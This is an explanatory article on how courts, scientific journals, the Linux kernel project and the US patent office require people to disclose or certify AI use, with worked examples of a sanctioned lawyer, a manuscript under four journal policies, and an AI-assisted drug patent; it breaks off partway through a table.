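# How journals, patent offices, courts and code repositories record AI contributions under changing disclosure rules

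## What disclosure rules ask for and why they change

A disclosure rule requires people to say whether, or how, they used artificial intelligence in work they submit to an institution. Since 2023, scientific journals, courts, patent offices and open-source software projects have issued rules or guidance on disclosure. Most of these concern generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code in response to a request. Many institutions have since rewritten their rules, and some have dropped them.

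A Dallas lawyer broke one of these rules while representing a client who was suing KIPP Texas, a network of charter schools. The lawyer had ChatGPT compare two job descriptions and put the output into the client's sworn declaration as direct quotations. Eleven of the quoted statements did not exist, and the lawyer had left out the notice of AI use that the local rules required on a brief's first page. In *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's costs of replying and to take two hours of courses on AI.

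### Disclosure, certification, authorship and provenance

Several related ideas are easy to confuse here. Disclosure is information about AI use that accompanies the work. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), a consultation paper for a planned international standard, counts as disclosure anything a research article contains about AI for the sake of transparency, whether in the main text or in a statement at the end. A certification is a signed statement that something is true, for instance that every case cited in a brief exists, and a person who signs a false one risks a penalty. Authorship is a status that brings credit and responsibility. Inventorship is its counterpart in patent law. In the United States, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, meaning whoever formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention.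 A provenance record stays with a piece of work and records who or what made it, with which tools, when, and who checked it.

A brief can carry one of these without the others. Take one that a lawyer wrote with ChatGPT's help and files in federal court in Dallas. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), a notice on page one is enough. The lawyer need not say which parts the tool wrote unless the judge asks, and the notice contains no promise that anyone checked the citations. Now file the same brief in a Florida state court. There, under the amendments that the Supreme Court of Florida announced in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), whoever signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", and lower courts may not demand a disclosure of AI use on top. The Dallas notice discloses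 AI and vouches for nothing; the Florida signature vouches for the citations and discloses nothing. (A signature in federal court carries other promises under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, with or without AI, and the lawyer in the KIPP case broke that rule too.)

Some rules combine the two. In Dallas, a brief without the notice counts as a certification that AI had no part in it, so the lawyer certified something false by omitting the notice. Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Colorado requires both statements to be explicit. Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025), a general rule for the judge's own cases, requires every filing to state whether its drafters used generative AI. If they did, each of them must certify that a person reviewed the AI-generated language for accuracy and that the citations refer to real authorities.

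Even Wang's double statement falls well short of a provenance record. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka et al., 2026) suggests that a useful account covers the tool and its version, the task, the outputs the author accepted or rejected, and the changes the author made. If the Dallas lawyer had kept notes like that and put each ChatGPT quotation beside the page it supposedly came from, the eleven fabrications would have been hard to miss.

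### What the rules are for

Institutions give several reasons for wanting to know about AI use, often more than one in the same document. The most common is to establish who is responsible, and journals, courts, software projects and patent offices agree that it must be a human. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, holds people "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of AI-assisted content and tells authors not to list an AI tool as an author. The JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's group of journals, kept the same principle when it revised its guidance in August 2026. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), authors are responsible for everything they submit, whether a person or a machine produced it.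 Florida's rule binds whoever signs, lawyer or not. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must add a "Signed-off-by" line to their changes. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding that line because only a human can legally make the promise behind it. US patent law allows only humans to be inventors. The patent office has updated its AI guidance piecemeal while keeping existing disclosure duties in force, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Issues Guidance on AI*.

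Other rules settle legal rights. A US patent depends on a person having conceived the invention, so the facts that matter are what that person thought of and when, and the name of the software matters little. A contributor who adds the kernel's sign-off certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

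A third reason for disclosure is to show reviewers which parts need closer checking. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* notes that tools can multiply contributions while reviewers' time stays scarce, and the kernel's developers want to know which portions came from a person and which from a tool. Research editors also want disclosure to be useful after publication. The World Conference on Research Integrity's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2025) gives the example of a model found to be faulty after publication. If authors named the model, readers can work out which findings to doubt. Committees that investigate misconduct would use the same statements.

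Finally, institutions want to measure how much AI people use. The kernel project asks for a second line, "Assisted-by", naming the AI agent and model version, because attribution "helps track the evolving role of AI", according to its documentation. This line and the sign-off are commit trailers, which sit at the end of the message that a programmer saves with a code change.

| Purpose | Facts the institution needs | Facts it can do without |
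|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility | Who signed, and what they vouched for | Which tool they used |
| Deciding legal rights | What each person contributed | How common AI use is |
| Directing reviewers | Which parts a tool produced, and how someone tested them | Who owns the result |
| Measuring AI use | Tool, version and date, always in the same form | Whether the work is correct |

### When a rule collects the wrong facts

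Because these needs differ, a rule that serves one of them can be nearly useless for another. If the Dallas lawyer had complied and put the notice on page one, the judge would have learned that AI had played some part in the brief, but not which quotations were false. The notice the lawyer filed afterwards went through the errors one by one over ten pages, and with it the judge could let the client file again without the AI-generated material. A page-one notice is a reasonable warning, but a judge who has to sort good passages from bad needs an itemised record.

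*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) analysed 13,867 disclosure statements from two computer science conferences, EMNLP 2025 and ICLR 2026, and surveyed 109 researchers about what such statements should contain. The researchers consistently expected authors to declare that they took responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of the statements at EMNLP and 77% at ICLR had no such declaration. The researchers also thought disclosure was most necessary where AI had generated synthetic data, helped to build a theory or proposed a hypothesis, and rarely necessary where it had edited a paper for readability. Yet authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 had a disclosure policy, and 29 of those borrowed closely from the rules of four large societies (AAAI, ACL, ACM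 and IEEE), none of which specifies which details a disclosure must include.

The missing declarations may matter less than those percentages suggest. Authors already accept responsibility when they submit a paper, so some of the people whom Weaver and colleagues consulted thought a further statement redundant and likely to become a formality. The 109 respondents also came through professional networks and mailing lists, and their answers varied widely. The mismatch over tasks is harder to dismiss. A statement that a model fixed the grammar doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether it suggested the hypothesis.

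A more detailed form would help with that, but only up to a point. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) argues that documenting the use of a model is different from being able to defend the resulting claims, and that institutions should not treat one as a substitute for the other. For example, a researcher might ask a model for a list of papers on a topic. If the researcher reads each paper, judges it independently and searches elsewhere for what the list missed, the model has done clerical work. If the researcher uses the list to decide which evidence counts, the model has shaped the argument. "I used a model to suggest citations" would be true in both cases. Mirończuk wants institutions that care about responsibility to ask authors to confirm that they followed sound practice, but concedes that a dishonest author could sign that as easily as any other statement.

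Weaver and colleagues point out that when an article contains no statement about AI, its authors may have used none, used it only in ways they thought trivial, used it heavily and kept quiet, or never considered the matter. Someone who measures AI use by counting statements cannot tell these cases apart. The Dallas court removed the ambiguity by giving a missing notice one legal meaning, but that helps judges impose penalties far more than it helps statisticians count AI use. Many respondents to the consultation's first round suggested requiring every author to make a statement, even if it is only "none". Opponents reply that this burdens everyone and singles AI out as a suspect technology.

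The kernel's arrangement avoids some of these difficulties by recording responsibility and tool use separately. "Signed-off-by" identifies who answers for a change, and "Assisted-by" identifies the tool, so readers don't have to infer one from the other.

### Why the rules change

The journal *Science* banned AI-written text and later allowed it, and the kernel project changed the name of its AI label within months. In contrast, Mohapatra and Pruthi found that the four computing societies had made only minor revisions to their rules, between one and four times each since early 2023, while the tools changed a great deal. Institutions that made larger changes were responding to the same few pressures.

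AI use has become ordinary, and ICMJE now calls it "ubiquitous". When the publisher Elsevier updated its journal policies in August 2026, Zhang (2026) explained in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* that AI tools were becoming part of everyday academic work. The people who receive the work use AI too. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a random-sample survey of US federal judges in which more than 60% of the 112 respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work and 30% used AI for legal research. A disclosure notice was informative when it distinguished a few unusual briefs or papers, but it gives readers little information when most would need one.

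AI tools have also been built into other software. People who opened ChatGPT in 2023 knew they were using AI, but a writer whose word processor finishes sentences, or a programmer whose editor fills in the next line, may not think of it that way. The Dallas rule covers any tool "capable of generating new content" in response to a prompt. That would seem to include a word processor with a writing assistant, so a careful lawyer may hesitate to leave the notice off any brief. Rule-makers have had to say what falls below the trigger, the kind or amount of AI use above which a rule applies. The kernel guidelines exempt spelling fixes, the completion of identifiers and the mechanical renaming of variables. For research, the ethicists Resnik and Hosseini, whose proposal Mirończuk summarises, would exempt phrase suggestions and models that form part of a larger system.

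Undisclosed AI use is hard to detect. Detection software wrongly flags human writing, especially formal academic prose and the English of non-native speakers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes research venues as no longer trying to catch every use and turning instead to disclosure and accountability. Disclosure rules therefore depend on honesty, and some medical authors have kept quiet for fear that editors would hold AI use against them, according to RheumNow. An experiment with 402 American laypeople, described by Mirończuk, gives that fear some support. Participants thought it less acceptable for a scientist to delegate part of a project to a language model than to a doctoral student, and they expected worse work from the model. Editors might judge differently, and the participants weren't told how the scientist had checked the output.

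Language models sometimes invent sources that look real, and these have turned up in court filings and, increasingly, in submissions to medical journals. The resulting alarm led to rules that ask people to vouch for their citations, which are easier to check than AI use. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists, no matter who or what wrote the filing. Florida's court gave invented authorities as its reason for changing the signature rule. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, followed in November 2026 with a rule that filers certify human verification of every authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). By then the problem may have been easing. Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant who tracks such cases worldwide, found fewer of them in 2026 than the year before,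 and credits greater awareness and better models.

Disclosure rules also change because they differ from one another. Florida's Supreme Court stepped in partly because several of the state's judicial circuits had each adopted their own AI order, leaving lawyers with what it called a "patchwork" of duties. Researchers who submit to different journals complain of a similar problem, and the proposed international standard is a response to it. Its drafters want a living standard with a process for updates. They warn that any separate AI statement might lock in a format that feels obsolete once AI use is fully normal.

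## Recording AI use in a research paper

A researcher who has used AI on a paper has to find the current rule, decide whether the use must be disclosed, name the tool and its purpose, put the statement where the journal wants it, and accept responsibility for the result. Journals agree almost completely about responsibility but differ on the other steps, and several have changed their requirements more than once since 2023.

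### Finding the rule in force

A journal's rule on AI use may come from its publisher, a scholarly society or its own editors, as an editors' panel explained in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026). Among the panellists' journals, the *Annals of Statistics* had no rule specific to generative AI and relied on its general standards for authorship and research integrity, whereas *JAMA* asked authors to disclose their use of AI, the prompt and the model.

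A journal can retract a paper even if its authors didn't know the rules on AI use. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted an article after its authors said they had used an AI tool to edit an image, according to Monnerat's *The NEJM Retraction and the Rules of AI in Research*. The authors said they hadn't known about the journal's AI policies. Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, thinks the problem is undisclosed or poorly documented AI use, not AI use itself.

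The disclosure rules for a paper depend on when it is submitted as well as on the journal. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published a policy on 7 October that applies only to new submissions, though the editors may still act on older papers if they judge that the AI use amounted to misconduct (BJPS, 2026). They also expect to change the policy as philosophers settle on what AI's role should be. JMIR Publications, which publishes the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, asks about AI again at every resubmission, so an author who uses a chatbot to revise a paper after peer review has a new use to declare. Because a policy page can change while a paper is under review, a dated copy saved with the manuscript files can settle later disputes about which version applied.

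Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* compares 49 policies from publishers, societies and individual journals, and can give an author a first look at what a publisher wants. Manusights, a company that sells pre-submission checks of manuscripts, read the policies on the publishers' own sites between 13 and 25 October 2026. It found that 44 make disclosure compulsory, 3 cover only AI that formed part of the research, and 1 has no requirement. It does not account for the remaining policy.

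The company's descriptions match the publishers' own wording, although it sells compliance checks and so has some interest in making compliance look difficult. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* matches the tracker's summary on the separate AI declaration, the description in the Methods section, the note in the caption of an AI-assisted figure and the exemption for spelling checkers. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* also fits the majority pattern, in which authors disclose the use in the manuscript and the published work includes a statement of which elements AI generated.

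The tracker assigns many of its 100 journals their publisher's policy without checking the journals' own instructions. For a while it missed that *BMC Medicine* and *Genome Biology*, both Springer Nature titles, ask authors to describe AI use in the Methods. It also goes out of date quickly. The *AI Policy* (2026) of John Benjamins, which publishes linguistics books and journals, dates from 26 November, a month after Manusights finished. Manusights checked the open-access publisher PLOS on 16 October, and on 2 December Routledge (2026) announced in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* that PLOS had updated its AI policies.

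### Deciding whether the use reaches the trigger

*Science* has tried three policies on which AI uses authors must declare. The first was a ban on AI-generated material, which editor-in-chief Holden Thorp introduced on 26 January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. It covered text, figures, images and graphics. Thorp reasoned that authors already signed a licence certifying that their work was original, and text from ChatGPT was not. The formal wording allowed exceptions, since it barred AI-generated material "without explicit permission from the editors", in the version that two of the journal's editors, Vinson and Kmec, quote in *AI in Publishing*.

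The ban lasted less than ten months. On 16 November 2023 the *Science* journals began to accept AI-written content if authors declared it, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Thorp and Vinson said they had started with a very restrictive policy while they watched how scientists responded, and that ICMJE and two other editors' organisations had since changed their own policies. Under the new rule, authors had to disclose AI used as a component of the research or as an aid to "the writing or presentation of the manuscript", with no exception for small corrections.

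*Science* has since replaced that general requirement with a list that treats each use separately. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, whose publisher checked figures on the journal's site in October 2026, sets out the current position:

- Authors need not declare AI used to correct or refine their language for clarity, search the literature, gather references, or reformat data or code without changing what the code does.
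- They must declare AI used to draft text, translate the manuscript, edit charts of results, generate or analyse data, or write code that changes what a program does.
- They may not use AI to make or alter purely illustrative images unless the editor agrees.

The journal would therefore have prohibited the same polished paragraph in early 2023 and allowed it with disclosure at the end of that year. It now requires no disclosure.

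When Elsevier announced its updated policies on 18 August 2026, Zhang explained that basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks need no declaration, but substantive changes to sentence structure, organisation or content do. An author who only asks a chatbot to "fix the English" may get back a paragraph with half its sentences restructured, which would need a declaration. The safe way to decide is to compare the text before and after, regardless of what the prompt asked for.

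Under Elsevier's policy, authors need not disclose AI features in specialist assistive technology they use for a disability, provided the features serve only accessibility. They also need not mention a reference manager such as EndNote if they leave its generative features off, but they must declare any AI tool they use to select, collate, generate or edit references. Under the *Science* list, authors need not disclose using AI to gather references. John Benjamins does not require them to disclose using AI to format references, but advises against using generative AI for this because it may introduce errors.

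ICMJE does not exempt spell-checking and grammar correction from disclosure. Its *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes these uses of AI as generally acceptable and says that editors must consider AI-generated content in the context of the work. But the same passage tells editors to ask authors whether and how they used AI, and tells authors to disclose it. An author submitting to a medical journal that follows ICMJE should therefore mention the grammar check, which takes one sentence, unless the journal's own policy exempts it.

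Of these approaches, the *Science* list is probably the easiest to apply, because an author can look up a task and find an answer. Two careful people could disagree about whether Elsevier's term "substantive" applies to the same paragraph. But the *Science* list also leaves some cases unclear. It exempts refining language for clarity but not drafting, and a chatbot that turns rough notes into clean prose does a bit of both.

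### Naming the tool and its purpose

ICMJE asks for at least the name of the tool and what the author used it for. Elsevier also asks for the extent of the author's oversight. *Science* asks for the model name and version number. *JAMA* and its sister journals also ask for the manufacturer and dates of use, according to Manusights. The engineering society IEEE asks authors to name the sections that the AI system produced.

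The model's version matters as well as its name, since a fault may affect only one release. Elsevier requires authors who used AI in their research, or to make a data visualisation, to give the tool's name, version and developer. But its template for the general declaration has blanks for the tool's name and the reason for using it, and none for the version. An author who drafted a literature review with ChatGPT can therefore follow the template exactly without telling readers which of many models did the drafting. Authors can still add the version, as nothing in the policy prevents it.

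In November 2023, *Science* asked for "the full prompt used in the production of the work". It seems to have relaxed this since, because Manusights' account of its current guidelines mentions the model's name and version but not the prompt. JMIR Publications still asks authors to save their original prompts, the responses and the complete transcripts, and to submit all the AI conversations behind a manuscript as an appendix, so that reviewers and readers can judge how much of the text came from a machine. It also asks them to set any AI-generated text apart in a block quotation, a text box or a figure.

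A transcript gives a reader far more information than a one-line statement. It can show, for instance, whether the author or the chatbot first proposed an explanation for a result. But months of work with a chatbot may produce hundreds of pages, which few reviewers will read. The block-quotation rule is hard to follow when the author has rewritten a generated paragraph three times and nobody can tell which words came from the tool.

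Elsevier's approach seems more workable. Authors publish a short declaration and keep a separate record of the tool, the model and how they used it. The publisher suggests saving logs, prompts and outputs, along with evidence of how the author reviewed them, such as tracked changes or annotated drafts. Editors may ask to see this material but readers never see it, so its usefulness depends largely on how often editors ask.

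Some rules are much vaguer. AAAI, a society of AI researchers, tells authors to disclose any use of generative AI but, as Mohapatra and Pruthi found, gives them little guidance on when or where. The journal rules above are specific enough for an author to know when a statement is complete, though they may not require the information readers want.

### Putting the statement in the right place

Most journals ask authors to report AI used in the research in the Methods section, because a reader trying to repeat an analysis will look there for the software. They ask for AI used in the writing to be reported somewhere else. ICMJE chose the acknowledgments, where authors would also credit a human copy editor. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* treats writing assistance, language editing and proofreading as contributions that should be acknowledged but do not by themselves make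 someone an author.

Among the 49 policies that Manusights compared, the statement on AI use most often goes in the Methods (31 policies), followed by the acknowledgments (20) and a separate AI declaration (9). The counts add up to more than 49 because many policies require different uses to be disclosed in different places.

Some publishers have since moved the statement out of the acknowledgments. JMIR Publications did so in October 2026. Authors now answer a question about AI use when they submit a manuscript, and JMIR compiles their answers into a disclosure statement in its own section at the end of the article. It tells authors not to repeat the information in the acknowledgments. According to Manusights, *The Lancet* now also wants a separate declaration at the end of the manuscript, with research use described in the Methods. Elsevier already had a separate declaration. Its current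 heading refers to AI in "the manuscript preparation process", while an older one referred to "the writing process", so anyone searching published articles for these statements will need to search for both phrases.

JMIR asks every author about AI use on a form, whereas an acknowledgments section depends on the author remembering to mention it. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* gets a similar result without a form by requiring every manuscript to include a paragraph on AI, with set wording for authors who used none.

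Authors forget that the cover letter is a second place to disclose AI use. ICMJE and *Science* both want AI use described there as well as in the paper. The letter goes to the editor and is not usually published, so a disclosure that appears only there informs the decision to publish but does not reach readers. An author submitting to *Science* has to read two documents to find both requirements, because the list of uses gives the section of the paper for each declaration, while the request for a note in the cover letter is in the editorial policies.

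Because of these differences, a disclosure statement written for one journal may not suit another. Suppose a medical journal rejects a paper whose acknowledgments mention ChatGPT, and the author sends the paper to an Elsevier journal. The disclosure may contain adequate information but be in the wrong place and lack the sentence about reviewing the output that Elsevier's template includes. Manusights reports that authors commonly send a paper to a new publisher with the old disclosure unchanged.

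### Accepting responsibility

Journals generally don't allow an AI tool to be listed as an author, however much of the work it did. Thousands of them updated their policies to rule this out in a single week of January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, took the same position that year because a tool cannot take responsibility for submitted work, as *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) recounts. Of the 49 policies Manusights compared, 45 rule out AI authors and 4 don't address the matter.

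ICMJE's definition of an author makes the reasoning easy to follow. An author must meet all of four conditions:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version to be published;
4. agreement to be accountable for the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

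A capable AI system can now do much of what the first two conditions describe, so the refusal to accept AI as an author rests on the last one. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) concludes that even tools that can carry out research independently fall short, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. On this argument, better performance doesn't bring an AI system any closer to authorship. Pennock says scientists who use such agents have a duty to oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

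One objection to keeping AI tools off the byline is that the byline becomes a poor guide to who did the work, because it omits an agent that ran every analysis but includes a colleague who helped to interpret the data and commented on a draft. ICMJE acknowledges that authorship does not tell readers what each person contributed, and it encourages journals to publish that information separately. An AI statement can do the same for a tool. Under ICMJE's definition, someone who merely approves a paper that an agent designed, analysed and wrote would seem to fail the first condition for authorship. If nobody else was involved, the paper would have no qualified author. Elsevier comes close to the same view by listing, among inappropriate uses of AI, generating sections of a manuscript without a genuine intellectual contribution from the author.

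Taking responsibility for AI-assisted work involves checking it first. Elsevier requires authors to verify their references, since a fabricated one may lead to rejection. If they used AI to translate their own text, someone who understands both languages and the science well should check the result. Elsevier's template ends with a sentence in which the authors state that they reviewed the content and take full responsibility for it. John Benjamins provides a similar one. Authors who write a disclosure from scratch often leave this statement out, and using a template is an easy way to avoid that.

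ICMJE recently changed the possible consequences for authors who do not disclose AI use. In January 2024, it revised its recommendations to tell authors to report writing help in the acknowledgments and the use of AI for data collection, analysis or figure generation in the Methods (ICMJE, 2024). ICMJE (2026) kept those instructions almost word for word and added a separate section on AI, with parts for authors, reviewers and editors. Much of the new section deliberately repeats the old text for readers who consult only the section they need, but the part for authors, *Use of AI by Authors*, adds a warning that nondisclosure "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances" and may require corrective action. The 2024 authorship guidance told authors to disclose but attached no consequence. The committee also warns editors that authors may not admit to AI use even when asked.

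*Science* has gone the other way. In January 2023 it treated violations of the ban as scientific misconduct, like plagiarism or altered images. Manusights reports that the current guidelines no longer say this. Instead, editors may decline a manuscript for inappropriate AI use, and the journal handles integrity concerns under COPE's procedures. The two changes are largely compatible. A ban needs a severe penalty because any use breaks it. Once a journal permits most uses, concealment is the main offence left, and its seriousness depends on what the author concealed.

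### One manuscript under four rules

Suppose a hospital researcher used ChatGPT for three tasks while writing a paper on infections after surgery. It polished the English in the Discussion, which the researcher had written, drafted the Introduction from the researcher's notes, and wrote the script that fitted the statistical model. The table shows what the researcher would have to disclose under each of four rules.

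| Rule | Polishing the English | Drafting the Introduction | Writing the analysis code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science*, January 2023 | Not allowed if the tool produced the new wording, unless the editors gave permission | Not allowed unless the editors gave permission | Allowed, with disclosure in the Methods |
| *Science*, November 2023 | Note in cover letter and acknowledgments; details in the Methods; tool, version and full prompt | Same | Same |
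| ICMJE, 2026 | Tool and purpose, in cover letter and acknowledgments | Same; editors judge the use in context | Tool and purpose, in cover letter and Methods |
| Elsevier, 2026 | Nothing for basic corrections; AI declaration if the tool restructured sentences | AI declaration with tool, purpose and extent of oversight | Detailed description in the Methods, with tool, version and developer |

Under the first rule, the journal would not accept the Introduction even with a disclosure, so the researcher had to ask the editors for permission or rewrite the section by hand. The polished Discussion was a less clear case. The ban covered text generated by AI, and a corrected comma hardly counts as that, but a sentence that ChatGPT had recast plainly does. The ban did not mention code, and Thorp and Vinson later said the policy had always accepted AI in research if authors disclosed it in the Methods.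 If the script also drew the paper's charts, though, they might have counted as graphics "produced" by an AI tool, and the researcher would have done well to ask the editors.

By the end of November 2023 all three uses were allowed, but the prompts were difficult to report. If the researcher had pasted the Discussion into ChatGPT one paragraph at a time, the polishing alone might have taken twenty prompts. If they had closed the browser without saving the conversation, they could have named only the tool and perhaps the version.

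A journal that follows ICMJE asks for less detail, but in three places. The acknowledgments could read: "The author used ChatGPT to improve the English of the Discussion and to prepare a first draft of the Introduction from notes." The Methods would mention the code, and the cover letter would cover all of these uses. Individual journals may ask for more. For *JAMA*, the researcher would add the tool's version and manufacturer and the dates of use.

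At an Elsevier journal, the researcher first compares the old and new versions of the Discussion. If ChatGPT only corrected spelling and agreement, the declaration need not mention those edits. If it reorganised sentences, the declaration covers both the Discussion and the Introduction and describes how the researcher checked them. The Introduction must also reflect the researcher's own analysis and ideas. Having started from notes helps with that, and editing the draft thoroughly would help more. If ChatGPT suggested any of its references, the researcher must declare that too. For the code, the researcher might write in the Methods: "We wrote the regression script with ChatGPT (OpenAI, version as recorded in the supplement), tested it on simulated data with known coefficients, and read every line before running it on the patient records." Beyond the tool's name, this gives a statistical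 reviewer usable details of how the code was checked.

If the researcher sent the paper to *Science* today, the polishing would need no declaration. The drafting would be declared in the acknowledgments and the code in the Methods, both with the model's name and version, and the cover letter would need a note as well. The requirement for code has hardly changed since January 2023, while polishing English with AI was first banned, then allowed if the full prompts were disclosed, and now needs no disclosure. An author cannot know which rules will apply when a paper reaches a journal, perhaps after two rejections elsewhere. For example, the sentence that Elsevier prints would not have been enough for *Science* in November 2023, because it omits the prompts. A private log kept during the work, with the tool, version, date, task, prompts and checks, would supply the details for any of these statements.

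## Recording the human part of an AI-assisted invention

A US patent application has no field for AI use. The applicant names the inventors on a data sheet or in an oath or declaration, and each inventor signs a statement that they believe they are an original inventor, alone or jointly, of something the application claims. A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what its owner can stop others from making or selling. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) generally presumes that the named inventors are correct. A chemist who worked out a molecule by hand fills in the same forms as one who got it from a model. Laboratory notebooks, prompt logs and emails record the difference.

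The office may still see those records. Everyone involved in an application must tell it about information that would defeat a claim. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) gives the example of evidence that an AI system made the contribution credited to a named inventor, though the office expected that applicants would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship. An examiner with a reasonable basis for doubt can also request information. Otherwise, the first outsider to read the chemist's notebook may well be a lawyer for a competitor trying to invalidate the patent years later.

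The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged the rule that inventors must be human by applying for patents on a food container and a light beacon and naming DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor. According to *Patent*, a page from The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the applications, he did so to be candid about how the inventions came about. The USPTO refused the applications in April 2020. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, upheld the refusal because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", a word that ordinarily means a human being. The judges noted that the case did not raise the question of inventions that people make with AI's help, a question the USPTO has since answered twice.

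### Two versions of the guidance

In February 2024 the office borrowed a test for joint inventors. When several people have worked on an invention, US courts decide who counts as an inventor by the three factors from *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998). Each person must:

1. contribute in some significant manner to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice (making it and showing that it works);
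2. make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the full invention;
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Someone who fails any one factor is not an inventor. The office reasoned that a single person working with an AI system had to pass the same test for every claim. Examiners were to reject any claim to which no human had contributed significantly.

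The office added five principles for applying the factors. Using AI does not disqualify a person from being an inventor. A person who only puts a problem to a model may not be an inventor, but one who writes a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Recognising that an output is valuable is not necessarily enough, but changing the output or experimenting with it successfully might be. Someone who designs or trains a model for the specific problem could qualify, but merely owning or overseeing the model is not enough.

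The office withdrew all of this in November 2025. The withdrawal followed an executive order that told agencies to revise the previous administration's AI policies, according to Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025). Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the *Pannu* factors apply only among humans. The office now classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment and research databases, and says they may generate ideas without becoming inventors.

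The ordinary test of conception still applies, as the Federal Circuit set it out in *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994). An inventor needs "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must also be clear enough that someone of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation.

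The USPTO's revised guidance could be harder for a lone inventor to satisfy than the 2024 version, although the law firm Cooley's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) calls the 2024 standard "heightened", which suggests that the revision helps applicants. In 2024, one person had to contribute significantly to each claim, and a model could supply the rest. Now that person must have known every limitation of the claimed invention. The revision does help in other ways, since nobody has to weigh the model's share any more and an inventor may take ideas from a model as freely as from a book.

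The emphasis in invention records has moved from how much the person contributed to what the person had in mind, and when. A dated description of the claimed invention now matters most, because the USPTO holds that an inventor who cannot describe an invention with particularity cannot later prove they possessed it. Law firms still advise clients to document the human contribution. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) also recommends keeping the names of AI systems out of application materials, so the private record may be the only place that names the model.

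### Why the courts may decide differently

Neither version of the guidance binds a court. The USPTO acknowledged in 2024 that its guidance lacked the force of law and that rejections would still be based on the substantive law. Congress wrote the requirement to name the inventor, and the Federal Circuit interprets it. A judge hearing a patent challenge therefore does not have to treat AI as a laboratory instrument, even if the office tells its examiners to. As of mid-November 2026, no judge had ruled on that approach, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody.

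A patent that names the wrong inventors is invalid unless the list can be corrected. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2026), the Federal Circuit held a patent invalid because an omitted inventor could not be located and so could not be added. The patent attorneys Goldstein and Holman argue in *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026) that AI can create a similar problem. On their argument, if a model contributed something that would have made a human colleague a joint inventor, the named person's conception was incomplete and the list of inventors was wrong. The list can't be corrected, because the law doesn't allow an AI system to be named as an inventor.

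It is doubtful that the inventor list is wrong. The statute requires the individuals who invented to be named, and since a model is not an individual, a court could conclude that nobody is missing. The USPTO took that view even in 2024. But this answer doesn't help with a patent claim that no person conceived. Nixon Peabody's lawyers read *Fortress Iron* as a sign that one such claim could invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that do have human inventors. The records therefore need to connect a person to each claim separately.

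### A chemist, 200 molecules and one claim

Suppose a chemist wants a drug that blocks a particular enzyme. The chemist asks a commercially available generative model for 200 candidate molecules, makes 12 of them and claims one of those, number 83, exactly as the model generated it. The table shows how much each notebook entry would help under the two versions of the guidance.

| Notebook entry | February 2024 guidance | November 2025 guidance |
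|---|---|---|
| 2 March: the enzyme, the binding site and the properties wanted | Not enough alone | Not enough alone, since it is a research plan |
| 9 March: the prompt, the model's version and all 200 structures | Could show a significant contribution, if the prompt was built to draw out a particular solution | Shows where the structure came from; helps prove conception only as far as the prompt describes the molecule |
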